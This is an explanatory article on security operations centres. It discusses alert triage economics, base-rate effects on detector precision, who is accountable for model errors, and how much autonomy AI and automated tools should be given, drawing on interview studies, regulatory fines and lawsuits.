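The warnings in this case came from colleagues who had noticed suspicious activity, not from a machine, but the case shows how the incentives can reverse. A provider's analyst sends a doubtful alarm to a customer and moves on to the next ticket, but the SingHealth manager would have had to deal with the consequences of his report whether or not the attack was real, so keeping quiet must have seemed easier.

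He was wrong about that. The Edge Singapore reported that the company fired him in January 2019 and fined seven others. A penalty like this may persuade other managers to report sooner, but it could also lead them to report everything, or to make sure no record shows when they first heard of a problem.

### Who answers for a model's mistake?

One security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues asked who is responsible when a language model makes a mistake: the analyst, the SOC manager, the chief information security officer or the vendor. He imagined telling a customer that ransomware had encrypted its files because a model had been wrong. He said the customer wouldn't care about the technology but would "want accountability."

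Participants in the same study also said that analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI system. The researchers list this among the human factors behind over-reliance. The evidence is what participants perceived and reported in interviews, and nobody measured how accountable people felt or how carefully they checked. If the participants are right, an AI assistant could weaken an analyst's sense of responsibility even when the analyst still has to sign the report.

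Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her main examples were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

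Elish's idea fits an analyst who must approve a stream of opaque verdicts with a minute for each. The analyst formally makes the final decision but can't see the grounds for the verdict and has no time to investigate the event. The idea fits much less well if the analyst could have read the logs and chose not to. None of the SOC studies described so far tested whether analysts actually take the blame for their tools' mistakes, so nobody has yet shown that the risk Elish describes is common in SOCs.

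Most of Thurner's participants thought language models should lean toward false positives, and one wanted to leave "the final verification to humans". That makes sense if humans have time to verify, but it could make the risk worse. A model that leans this way produces more false alerts for analysts to override, and they may later have to defend each override. The model's maker can point out that the model raised the alert.

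### Fines, contracts and lawsuits

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined two companies in the outsourcing group Capita a total of £14 million over a March 2023 attack in which hackers stole data about more than 6.6 million people. According to the ICO's *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice* (2025), Capita's EDR product raised an alert within ten minutes of an employee downloading a malicious file, but the SOC didn't isolate the machine until 58 hours later. The attackers took over an administrator's account in just over four hours.

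The alert was fairly clear. It was in plain English, had the second-highest severity rating, identified the machine's address and came with steps for the analyst to follow. But Capita is understood to have had one analyst per shift. Its target was to respond to 95 percent of such alerts within an hour, and from November 2022 to March 2023 it managed 19 to 29 percent a month. Capita said the SOC was handling an unusually high number of alerts. The ICO accepted that the number had risen but noted that the SOC had done even worse in December and January, when there were fewer alerts.

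The ICO looked at months of response times, concluded that the SOC had systemic problems, such as too few staff, too little training or inefficient processes, and penalized the companies. If it had asked only who was on duty that morning, it would have found one overloaded analyst. Penalizing the companies is close to the reverse of a moral crumple zone, although the ICO's powers in this case concerned their duty to protect personal data, and its decision doesn't show how Capita treated its own staff.

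Capita objected that the ICO should not judge it by the one-hour target because the target was internal. The ICO replied by comparing it with the targets of 16 other managed SOC services, which ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour. Capita also said that its contracts with clients usually set less demanding response times and some set none.

Even a strict response-time guarantee doesn't protect a customer from a wrong verdict. A provider that has promised to respond within an hour keeps its promise even if an analyst wrongly dismisses a real attack after five minutes. Vendors' standard terms commonly limit how much a customer can recover and disclaim any promise to stop every attack. A customer who wants compensation for a missed detection may therefore need a more specific promise, such as a duty to report certain kinds of activity.

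A lawsuit filed in New Jersey in September 2025 concerns such a failure to report. Ace American Insurance paid more than $500,000 after a ransomware attack on the staffing company CoWorx, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025). Ace then sued two of CoWorx's suppliers, including the security company Trustwave, for negligence and breach of contract (National Law Review, 2025).

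Ace alleges that Trustwave's software detected the intrusion four days after it began, but that Trustwave rated the alert "moderate" and so didn't tell CoWorx. The attackers encrypted the company's machines five days later. According to the complaint, as reported in Carrier Management (2025), a higher rating would have given CoWorx the chance to investigate and back up its files. These are one side's claims, and Ace also blames the other supplier for setting up the servers incorrectly. But if courts hold providers liable for ratings that were too low, providers will have a strong reason to rate more alerts "high", and their customers will receive more false alarms.

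A Delaware judge reportedly dismissed an insurer's implied-warranty claims against the security company Trustwave over a data breach, but let other claims proceed (Salvatore, 2016, *Trustwave Must Face Some Insurer Claims Over Data Breach*). Implied-warranty claims rely on guarantees that the law reads into a contract.

The defendants in both suits were companies. The best-known American cases against individuals involve executives and concern what they disclosed, not a decision to close an alert. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony after a data breach. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the security chief of the software company SolarWinds in 2023, accusing him of misleading investors, and dropped the case in 2025. An analyst who makes an honest mistake probably faces more risk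 from an employer than from a court.

### Reviewing incidents without blame

In a blame-free review, the people involved in an incident explain what they did and why, and the organization agrees not to punish honest mistakes. Reviewers look for causes the SOC can fix, so they ask what the alert showed, how many other alerts were waiting, and whether the analyst had access to the logs needed to resolve it. Firing the analyst who closed the ticket would not fix causes such as understaffing or an unclear verdict from the tool.

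The main argument for a blame-free policy is that a SOC needs its staff to admit mistakes early. An analyst who realizes at lunchtime that an alert they closed at nine was real can still limit the damage by saying so, but is less likely to speak up if the last person who did was fired. The same applies to reporting something that may be a false alarm. The SingHealth manager might have reported sooner if he had expected thanks for a mistaken warning, though the policy would not have spared him the calls for updates, which seem to have worried him just as much.

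There are good objections to promising analysts that they won't be punished. An organization still has to be able to discipline someone who hides a breach or repeatedly closes alerts without opening them, and staff may not trust a promise with exceptions. A provider can forgive its analyst but can't make the customer do so. Lawyers may also discourage a candid written review if an insurer could later use it in court.

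It is uncertain how much blame-free reviews would change how analysts handle alerts. The studies by Alahmadi, Thurner and Banstola did not compare SOCs that punish mistakes with SOCs that don't, and none measured how blame affects overrides. A SOC that adopted these reviews could track whether its analysts escalated fewer harmless alerts, but it would also have to check a sample of closed tickets, because escalations would fall too if analysts became careless.

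Checking a sample would also let the SOC find alerts that an analyst had rejected for a good reason and credit that analyst.

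## Who decides which verdicts may act without an analyst?

Managers, security administrators, governance teams and vendors mostly decide which verdicts take effect without an analyst; analysts rarely do. Security chiefs say they are most willing to let software act alone when somebody can undo the action. That test works fairly well for isolating a laptop but badly for closing an alert, because although anyone can reopen the alert, they must first find out that closing it was a mistake.

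### From adding context to closing alerts

When the clerk's laptop sets off an alert, the software might only add context, such as the laptop's owner and the reputation of the address it contacted. If the SOC delegates a little more, the software also recommends isolating the laptop, and the analyst does so by hand. At the next level of delegation, the software prepares the isolation and carries it out if the analyst approves. The analyst still makes the decision, but approving takes one click and refusing may take a 15-minute investigation.

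The SOC can also let the software isolate the laptop without an analyst and notify the staff afterward, so that they can release it. Finally, the software can classify the download as harmless and close the alert, in which case an analyst may never see it.

A SOC can use different options for different cases. It could let a product isolate laptops at night, require approval for servers, and leave every alert about an administrator's account to an analyst. SOCs also don't always delegate in this order. A SOC that already lets exclusions and vendors' filters dismiss alerts may still refuse to let software disconnect a laptop.

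### A wrong isolation and a wrong closure

Suppose the invented SOC from earlier, with 200 alerts a day, 8 of them real attacks, lets a product isolate machines. One day the product isolates six, four of them compromised. The other two belong to employees who can't work and soon phone the help desk. By the afternoon the SOC knows that the product was wrong two times out of six, and it has released both machines. Some mistakes do much more harm. A SOC manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues worried about software that blocks a legitimate partner's web domain or isolates a critical server.

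Now suppose the product closes 150 of the 200 alerts by itself, and one of the 150 is an attack. Nobody phones to report the mistake. The analysts have 50 alerts left, and attacks now make up 14 percent of their queue, up from 4 percent. The product closed 149 of the 150 alerts correctly, or 99.3 percent, but it also hid one of the day's eight attacks. Accuracy is a poor measure here because closing all 200 alerts unread would be 96 percent accurate.

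Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how much of the queue an alert-filtering product removes at a fixed rate of missed attacks. In this example, the product removes 75 percent of the queue and misses 12.5 percent of the attacks. A manager can decide whether to accept that trade-off, which the 99.3 percent figure hides.

The SOC could look for the missed attacks by reopening a random 15 of the 150 closed alerts each day. This would take almost four of the 37.5 hours that the product saves, and would have a one in ten chance of including that day's missed attack. The SOC would still miss most of the attacks, but within a few weeks it would probably learn that the product is closing alerts about real ones.

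Without such a sample, a manager may judge the two kinds of automation by the complaints they cause. A product that isolated two healthy laptops may lose its permission to act without an analyst, while one that hides an attack every day may keep it because its mistakes are harder to see.

### Managers want more automation than analysts do

In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten SOC managers and eight analysts for about 45 minutes each. Thirteen worked in their own organization's SOC and five for outside providers, in sectors that included airlines, banking and education. The researchers recruited six of the 18 by asking earlier participants to suggest their manager or one of their analysts. This let the researchers compare two views of the same SOC, but it also meant that a manager could choose which analyst they interviewed.

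The table shows what share of each group reported some of the problems.

| Problem | Analysts | Managers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Poor visibility of devices and the network | 71% | 60% |
| Too little automation | 33% | 78% |
| Slow response | 20% | 50% |
| Ineffective performance measures | 50% | 10% |
| Malfunctioning tools | 38% | 67% |
| Too many false positives | 13% | 20% |

These percentages come from very few people, and not everyone answered every question. Seven managers wanted more automation, but the analysts' 33 percent could be as few as one person out of three. The figures on malfunctioning tools are even less reliable, because the paper's table lists three of the eight analysts as having this problem, while its text reports that three of the eight said they did not.

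The managers wanted automation mainly for speed. One had set time limits for dealing with attacks, from 30 minutes for the most urgent to 48 hours for the least, and the SOC met them 87 percent of the time. The manager wasn't satisfied, and when the interviewer asked how to improve the figure, answered "Automation." An analyst complained that management treats automation as "more important than the work itself" and doesn't notice the loss of quality. Analysts did welcome some automation, though. Another analyst was pleased that software now collected performance figures from 20 clients in a couple of minutes instead of an hour.

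The disagreement over performance measures makes the disagreement over automation harder to settle. Managers relied mostly on counts and times, such as the number of tickets resolved and the average time to close an incident. Software that closes alerts in seconds would improve both, even if it closed some alerts about real attacks. The analysts who distrusted these measures would have no better ones to use in arguing against the software.

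Fifteen of the 18 participants said that false positives were not a major issue for their SOC. All the participants corrected noisy detections by hand, and some were confident that they did it well. The manager with the time limits said that removing every false positive was possible but would mean missing some real attacks. This result fits poorly with the complaints in later interviews, perhaps because these SOCs had tuned their tools better, or because managers made up more than half of the sample and don't have to read the alerts. Even so, one analyst said that nobody should fully trust automation because of false positives. Software that acts on a false alarm can lose somebody a day's work, whereas an analyst who reads the alert first loses only a few minutes.

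Organizations sometimes keep a tool from acting for reasons unrelated to trust. One manager had a device that detected a huge number of incidents but couldn't block any of them because it sat beside the network traffic. "We can see the activity, but we are still allowing it," the manager said. Moving the device into the traffic's path needed money that nobody had approved.

At Target, by contrast, the security team had switched off its new tool's automatic deletion of malware. This was a reasonable precaution because a wrong deletion could have damaged the systems its stores depended on. But nobody then acted on the alerts that mattered. A SOC that doesn't let software act on its own needs someone on duty with the authority to take the same actions.

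### What security chiefs would delegate

Between November 2023 and January 2024, Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts from 23 organizations about how much they would let AI do alone (*Navigating Autonomy*, 2024). Most were chief information security officers or held similar posts, and they had worked in security for 15 years on average. The researchers described five levels of autonomy, and the interviewees chose one for each of their own tasks.

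| Level | Where interviewees favored it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Work that needs context, creativity or personal responsibility | Summarizing information for risk management |
| Human approval | Actions that are not urgent but could have far-reaching effects | Isolating machines in a major incident |
| Human veto | Actions with far-reaching effects or that are hard to reverse | No clear example |
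| Execute and inform | Urgent actions, or ones that staff can reverse | Configuring firewalls |
| Full automation | Routine or low-impact work | Continuous security monitoring |

The interviewees first considered whether the task suited a machine, how urgent it was and how far they trusted the AI. They then weighed the benefit of letting the AI act against the risk, which depended on how often the AI would be wrong, how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it. If an attack would be damaging and they could undo the response, they preferred the software to act too soon rather than wait.

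The same action can therefore belong at different levels. Isolating a machine is reversible, and it is urgent in a ransomware attack, which one interviewee said sometimes breaks out less than an hour after the first infection. Yet isolation ended up under human approval, because the interviewees were thinking of major incidents, when the software might isolate systems that the whole company needs. They had trouble applying the veto level at all. If software isolates a server unless someone objects within five minutes, the veto is of little use at three in the morning, when nobody may be there to object.

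Interviewees would fully automate continuous monitoring. At that level of automation, they didn't want to be told about each action, because the messages would overwhelm them. But monitoring software constantly decides which events aren't worth reporting, so a security chief who would insist on approving the isolation of a laptop might let the same product ignore thousands of events without telling anyone.

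Interviewees expected to build trust in an AI tool much as they would with a new employee, by giving it minor tasks, watching it closely and allowing it more freedom as it proved reliable. This is sensible when mistakes come to light. But a tool that closes alerts could be given more freedom because nobody notices the attacks it misses, unless the people watching it also check the alerts it closed. One interviewee advised "never trust, and verify", and seven of the 27 said they did not trust AI.

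Roch and colleagues caution that most of these uses were hypothetical for their interviewees, who were mainly managers. The study is better evidence of how security chiefs reason than of what they have since allowed.

Thurner's more recent interviews included people with more experience of automation, and they still disagreed. One analyst called automated response too risky. Another thought acting late was riskier, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The first analyst worked for a managed provider and the second in an in-house SOC. That may explain part of the difference, since a provider that locks the wrong account locks out a customer. The two may also have had different actions in mind. An account is easy to unlock, but the company may already have lost a day's orders if a critical server has been off the network all night.

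The security chiefs in the study thought the volume of alerts they faced made automation unavoidable. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a language-model application to automate parts of incident response. It triages "impossible traveler" alerts, like the one about the Seattle and Moscow logins in Layman and Roden's experiment. Thurner and colleagues give no error rate for it and don't say whether it closes alerts without an analyst. The volunteers in Layman and Roden's experiment were right only about three quarters of the time, so the application could match a beginner without being perfect. But if it wrongly closes an alert, an intruder keeps using the account. Most of Thurner's participants wanted a person to verify a model's output before it took effect.

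### What products contain or close by default

Vendors can decide much of this for their customers, as Microsoft does with its "automatic attack disruption" feature. The feature combines signals from laptops, accounts and email into a single incident and acts if it detects an ongoing attack with high confidence. According to a guide on jeffreyappel.nl, it is on by default once the customer meets the technical requirements, so a SOC may already have automatic containment without ever having discussed it.

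The feature can suspend a user's account and block traffic from a compromised address. In a preview version, it can also isolate a device if it has "high confidence" that an attacker is using the device as a foothold. Microsoft limits how long the isolation lasts and keeps the device connected to the security services that investigators need, and staff can release it at any time. According to Microsoft, the small-business edition contains the device and the accounts on it as soon as it detects an attack by a human operator, and creates an incident for staff to read. Acting before staff review the incident is probably right for a company with nobody on duty at night.

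These actions meet the security chiefs' main conditions, because staff can see and reverse them. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes a page that lists each action and lets staff re-enable an account or release a device. But the vendor decides what counts as high confidence. The customer can mainly decide whom to exclude, and in Microsoft's 2024 instructions, only a global or security administrator could exclude a user account. Excluding administrators' emergency account prevents a dangerous lockout, but it also means that the software won't suspend that account if an intruder takes it over.

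Containment can also fail without the SOC noticing. Microsoft warns customers about using their own scripts to keep every active employee's account enabled. During an attack, such a script could re-enable a stolen account after the security product had suspended it. Both programs would be working as intended, and the SOC might still believe it had shut the intruder out.

CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning in a SANS Institute research paper that, in certain conditions, an attacker could use the feature to disable all of an organization's user accounts. The attacker would presumably have to make ordinary accounts look compromised. Limiting how many accounts the software may suspend in an hour would reduce this risk, but it would slow the response to an attack that really had compromised hundreds.

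Automatic closing usually gets less attention, partly because vendors give it other names. Sentinel's exceptions and Entra's later reassessments of sign-ins, for example, can close a case without an analyst. Some vendors now sell language-model agents as "AI SOC analysts", which investigate an alert and reach a verdict. A buyer should ask separately which threats such a product may contain and which alerts it may close, and whether the SOC can see a list of closed alerts as easily as a list of isolated machines.

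There is little independent evidence about how often such products are wrong. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI that filters, ranks, links or explains alerts, and only a small share tested a system in production or in the field. The rest mostly used public test data, simulations or limited examples. Some of the production evidence isn't independent either. The reviewers class a randomized trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot as evidence from vendors and preprints, and some of the peer-reviewed field tests they cite come from one of the reviewers, though colleagues without that conflict graded them. For now, a SOC that wants to know how many attacks a product would wrongly close on its network has to measure that itself.

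### When the software needed permission to read

During fieldwork by Hahn and colleagues, two doctoral students worked remotely with the company's SOC and developed several AI tools with its staff, including a query writer. The 18 participants included the security chief and the SOC's director. Analysts had asked for help with repetitive work, and one said that "any kind of automation that reduces the workload of analysts is welcome."

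One tool was meant to find machines that had stopped reporting to the company's security platform. It would look up each machine's status and owner, draft an email to the owner, and wait for the analyst to edit or approve it. To do this at a useful scale, it had to query several internal systems on its own, but the researchers' original proposal to the company's AI governance team covered only the server that ran the model. They submitted plans for controlling the tool's access and held several discussions with the team, but never got approval for the wider access. Analysts kept using the tool but supplied the data by hand, which removed much of the benefit.

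Here the analysts wanted more automation than the organization would allow, the opposite of the pattern in Kokulu's interviews. The access the tool lacked was modest, mainly for reading records. But the governance team had good reason to be cautious, because a model with access to internal systems can expose data or do damage if someone manipulates it.

Another tool had less authority and did better. It turned an incident's records into a draft account of what had happened and why, with evidence for each possible cause. The researchers instructed it to write "Not available in provided data" instead of guessing at missing details. Analysts treated its drafts as hypotheses. They considered whether they could check a draft quickly, whether the tool gave consistent answers, and whether checking took more effort than the draft saved. One new recruit regularly used it to start investigations.

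The researchers attribute this acceptance to building the tools with the analysts. That is plausible, since an early version of their query tool disrupted work and drew complaints until they changed it. But authority within the company also mattered. Early on, the researchers could often get approval just by mentioning a respected insider who supported the project, and busy analysts supplied examples for the query tool after the SOC's director told them to. The study covers one company, and the researchers judged the success of their own tools and ran no controlled test of performance. It shows that analysts kept using the tools, but not that their decisions improved.

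Software can also gain authority without anyone granting it. The manager who worried about isolated servers described how people skip one review of a model's output because the last few were fine, then skip another, until the model is making decisions and "we are not even noticing it." *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* (Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the supervision and configuration of AI agents a separate SOC function. Its staff could compare the authority a product has on paper with how analysts use it. A product is in effect acting alone if analysts approve 98 percent of its recommendations within five seconds.

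## Is analysts' skepticism rational?

Analysts are right to doubt that any one alert points to an attack, because attacks are so rare that most alerts from even a very accurate detector are about harmless activity. This doubt justifies checking a verdict but often doesn't justify ignoring it, since one missed attack can do more harm than hundreds of unnecessary checks. Analysts also make mistakes, and they rarely hear about attacks that no tool flagged.

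### Why an accurate detector raises mostly harmless alerts

Suppose 1 in every 10,000 events is an attack, and a detector raises an alert on 99 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless events. In a million events there are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99. It also raises an alert on 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are for attacks, a precision of 0.98 percent.

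Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the share of attacks that set off an alert, and *f* the share of harmless events that do. Precision is then

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here *f* covers benign triggers, to which Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the "99%", as well as false alarms.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a medical test example and then applied the same reasoning to computer networks. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could misfire on no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it caught only 70 percent of intrusions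 at the same false-alarm rate, 58 percent of its alarms would still be real.

The false-positive rate therefore matters much more than the detection rate, as the table shows for the million events above.

| Attacks that raise an alert | Harmless events that raise an alert | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 1% | 0.98% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 50% |

Axelsson believed that low precision would quickly "teach" a security officer to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate. He had no data on this, and Layman and Roden's later experiment found no sign of it within an hour. But when precision is low, an analyst is right to expect that the next alert is probably harmless.

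### When is a check worth its cost?

A check is worth making if the probability of an attack times the loss the check would prevent exceeds the cost of the check. At $20 per check, checking all 10,098 alerts would cost about $202,000 and find 99 attacks, a precision of 0.98 percent, so the break-even loss is about $2,040 per attack. If the average attack would do $10,000 of damage, the team should check every alert, even though about 99 checks in 100 will find nothing.

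This assumes that analysts always recognize an attack when they check. If they recognize only four in five, the break-even loss rises to $2,550. It also assumes that the attack can still do harm. If the product has already quarantined the file, a check may prevent very little.

People who agree on how accurate a detector is can still disagree about whether to check its alerts, because they have different losses in mind. In *AI ATAC 1*, Bridges, Weber and colleagues (2023) tested malware detectors for the US Navy and estimated what each would cost to use. They put the cost of triage at $35.05 an alert, mostly for half an hour of an analyst's time, and capped the damage from one piece of malware at $1,000. On those figures, an alert is worth checking only if it has at least a 3.5 percent chance of being real, so our alerts, at 0.98 percent, are not worth checking. The ransomware attack on CoWorx,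 by contrast, cost its insurer more than $500,000. A $20 check that would prevent a loss of that size is worth making even if the chance of an attack is 1 in 25,000.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) derives a similar threshold for escalating an alert. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a needless escalation, the analyst should escalate when the probability of an attack reaches about 9 percent, far below the 50 percent at which most people would call an event "probably an attack". In the paper's simulation, waiting for 70 percent confidence led to many more missed attacks. This is unsurprising, since the 70 percent cutoff was an assumption and no analysts were tested, but it shows how an analyst could read a score correctly and still set the threshold too high.

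*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) finds that acting on every signal is costly and that ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. A SOC with too few analysts has to settle somewhere between these extremes. Each check leaves less time for others, so analysts should start with the alerts where probability times loss is highest. It is rational to leave some alerts at the bottom of that list unread, even if checking each one would have been worth $20.

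### How local evidence changes the odds

Precision is only a starting point, because the analyst often has evidence the detector didn't use. The effect of that evidence is easiest to calculate with odds. In the example, 99 alerts are real and 9,999 are harmless, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 101. The analyst multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the share of real alerts that show the new evidence divided by the share of harmless alerts that show it.

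Suppose an alert flags a large transfer at 2 a.m. that matches the backup server's usual time and size. The analyst estimates that half of harmless alerts of this kind match the backup pattern, but only 1 percent of attacks do. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1:50, which lowers the odds of an attack from 1:101 to 1:5,050. If an attack would cost $50,000, the value of checking the alert falls from $490 to about $10, so the analyst can reasonably close it.

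However, this result depends on the 1 percent figure, which is a guess about how many attackers hide a theft among the nightly backups. If one in five does, the odds fall only to about 1 to 250, and the check is worth almost $200. Matching the destination as well would make the evidence stronger.

Local evidence can also raise the odds that an alert is a real attack. Suppose no machine in the company has ever contacted the destination, which is true of 60 percent of attacks and 3 percent of harmless alerts. The odds rise twentyfold, to about 1 to 5, at which almost any SOC should investigate.

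Having seen many similar alerts usually shouldn't change an analyst's estimate of the odds that a new one is real. The low precision already reflects how many of these alerts are harmless, so an analyst who starts from 0.98 percent and lowers it because "these are usually nothing" counts the same evidence twice.

### Does a habit of overriding pay?

Suppose an analyst has overridden 100 "malicious" verdicts, and a later investigation finds that 98 overrides were right and two closed real attacks. If each correct override saves *S* and each missed attack costs *M*, the overrides paid off only if

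98*S* > 2*M*, or *M* < 49*S*.

If a correct override saves only the $20 cost of checking an alert, overriding is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs less than $980. If it prevents a needless isolation that would have lost the company $400 of work, the limit is $19,600. A theft of payroll records could easily cost more than that.

An analyst who closes 100 alerts as false alarms and is right about 98 of them may still be no better than chance. If 0.98 percent of the alerts are attacks, closing 100 at random would miss about one, and this analyst missed two. If 4 percent are attacks, closing 100 at random would miss about four, so the analyst has halved the number of misses. A manager should therefore compare the error rate of the overrides with the precision of the alerts, meaning the share that are attacks.

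The SOC should also do this separately for each kind of alert. If analysts make no mistakes in ninety overrides of backup alerts and two in ten overrides of tunnel alerts, the same 98 percent of overrides are correct overall. In that case the SOC should probably stop the tunnel overrides and keep allowing the backup ones.

### Do detectors work as well outside the laboratory?

The detector in the example has known error rates, but a real one may do worse on a customer's network than it did in tests. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) argues that machine learning is better at recognizing activity similar to its training examples than at finding new attacks. It also points out that normal network traffic varies enormously. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022) reviews 30 papers from leading security conferences and finds methodological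 problems in every one, such as test data that didn't represent real use.

A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. If every attack in the training data came from one laboratory machine whose traffic carried an unusual "time to live" value, a model could score almost perfectly by looking for that value and then miss attacks from any other machine. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee to expose such shortcuts. It uses a model and its training data to produce a small, readable decision tree that imitates the model. They used it to find shortcuts and misleading correlations in published models, as well as models vulnerable to data unlike their training examples.

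These were research models, so the results don't show that commercial products have the same faults. But a customer who can't inspect a product can't rule those faults out, and a high score on somebody else's test doesn't help much. This is the best argument for being more skeptical of an opaque verdict than of a readable one with the same published accuracy. The argument weakens as the SOC builds its own record of how often the product is right.

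Tests of commercial products give analysts more reason to doubt a tool when it doesn't flag a file than when it does. In the 2023 test, Bridges and colleagues used 100,000 files, half of them malicious. They placed each file on a fresh virtual computer, waited about 90 seconds and opened it. When the four machine-learning endpoint products flagged a file as malicious, they were right 99.1 to 99.98 percent of the time, but they detected only 45 to 51 percent of the malicious files.

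Even that precision depends on half the files being malicious. The table shows how precision would change with the share of malicious files for the least precise of the four products, if its error rates stayed the same.

| Share of files that are malicious | Precision |
|---|---:|
| 50%, as in the test | 99.1% |
| 1.16%, as in the researchers' cost estimate | 57% |
| 0.01%, as in the example above | 1.1% |

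A vendor that advertises 99 percent precision and an analyst who complains that 99 percent of alerts are harmless could therefore both be right about the same product. At the lowest base rate, the product with the best reported precision would have a precision of 33 percent. However, the costs reported in the paper imply about four times as many false alarms for that product, which would lower its precision to 11 percent.

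In *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020) had earlier tested four products on 3,536 files. The products caught 34 to 55 percent of the malicious files, and all four missed the same 37 percent. The machine-learning product for individual computers caught 86 percent of the malicious 32-bit Windows programs but none of the malicious PDFs, Office documents or Java files, so the lack of an alert on one of those file types gave analysts no reason to think the file was safe.

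The tests also count against always preferring signatures to machine learning. On about 1,000 new malicious programs in the 2023 test, the two signature-based products caught about 4 percent, while the four machine-learning endpoint products caught 28 to 46 percent. These rates may understate what current products detect in real use, because the products have presumably changed since the test and the researchers made little effort to ensure that each piece of malware behaved as it would in an attack.

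There is still little field evidence to compare with these tests. Few of the studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed tested a system in a working SOC. The 2025 and 2026 field studies by Kersten, Teuwen, Banstola and their colleagues covered investigations, written rules and an AI assistant, but none measured the error rate of a commercial machine-learning detector.

### What 14 million alerts were about

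The most detailed count of a SOC's alerts is of alerts from written rules. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, whose SOC runs its own rules on the network monitor Zeek. The paper's table of alerts covers December 2020 to July 2022.

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
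|---|---:|---:|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 0.01 percent figure is so low mostly because the researchers did not count failed attempts as attacks. Most of those attempts were scans by outsiders looking for a way in, and the rules were right to report them. If attempts are counted, precision is at least 27 percent. About 2.7 million of the benign triggers were for information only, mainly notices that logging had failed, and nobody had claimed that those were attacks.

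In another way, the 0.01 percent figure overstates how common successful attacks were. One break-in caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, and two other incidents caused the remaining 13. The SOC therefore had three successful attacks to find among 14.4 million alerts.

In the largest of the three, an attacker got into a database server in November 2021 through an account that had no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning other machines, and an analyst cut the server off about three and a half hours after that. By then it had set off 1,100 alerts, while the average machine sets off 0.14 in four hours. One scanning alert was weak evidence of a break-in, but 1,100 from the same server were very strong evidence, which an analyst would have missed by judging each alert separately on its usual precision.

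The study also shows how easily local knowledge gets lost. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, turned out to be a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test its blocking system but never documented.

These figures come from one unusually open research network and exclude alerts from software on individual computers. The unknown 24 percent could include attacks that nobody recognized.

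### Analysts' own errors

Overruling a tool makes sense only if the analyst's judgment adds something. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC half an hour to judge six cases. The cases came from alerts that the SOC's ordinary rules had raised weeks earlier. Four were harmless and two were real threats.

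The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions but correctly explained only 22. Eleven analysts correctly judged some developers' traffic to be harmless, but only one could explain why. In another case, one analyst's explanation was "action was prevented, it is OK". An analyst who rejects a score because it comes without reasons may be replacing it with a judgment they can't explain either.

The analysts also disagreed with one another. Nine of the 12 recognized that a computer was contacting an attacker's server, so two of them picked at random would have had a 41 percent chance of giving different answers. Ten recognized the other threat, a malicious PowerShell script. Confidence and experience were poor predictors of how well an analyst would explain a case. Many analysts complained of missing information, though nearly everything they wanted was in the logs or the asset database.

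The base rate affects analysts' verdicts as well as a machine's. If analysts made mistakes at the same rate on a set of alerts of which 0.98 percent were attacks, only about 5 to 7 percent of the alerts they called real would be attacks. That is still roughly five to seven times the share of attacks among all the alerts.

The exercise was small and hurried, and the 83 percent is less certain than it looks. Moosmann and colleagues list one case as a false alarm in their table of cases but as a true alarm in a footnote. The exercise also tested how people judge alerts from rules, so it can't show whether these analysts would do better or worse than a learned model.

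People may also judge a model's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a person. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

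Such aversion could explain some of the distrust in SOCs, but probably less than it first appears. In those experiments the model was better than the person, whereas analysts seldom know whether their tools are better than they are. An analyst who trusts a product less after 99 harmless alerts has learned something accurate about its precision. The distrust would be aversion if the same analyst kept trusting a written rule or a colleague that was wrong just as often. None of the SOC interviews or field studies made that comparison.

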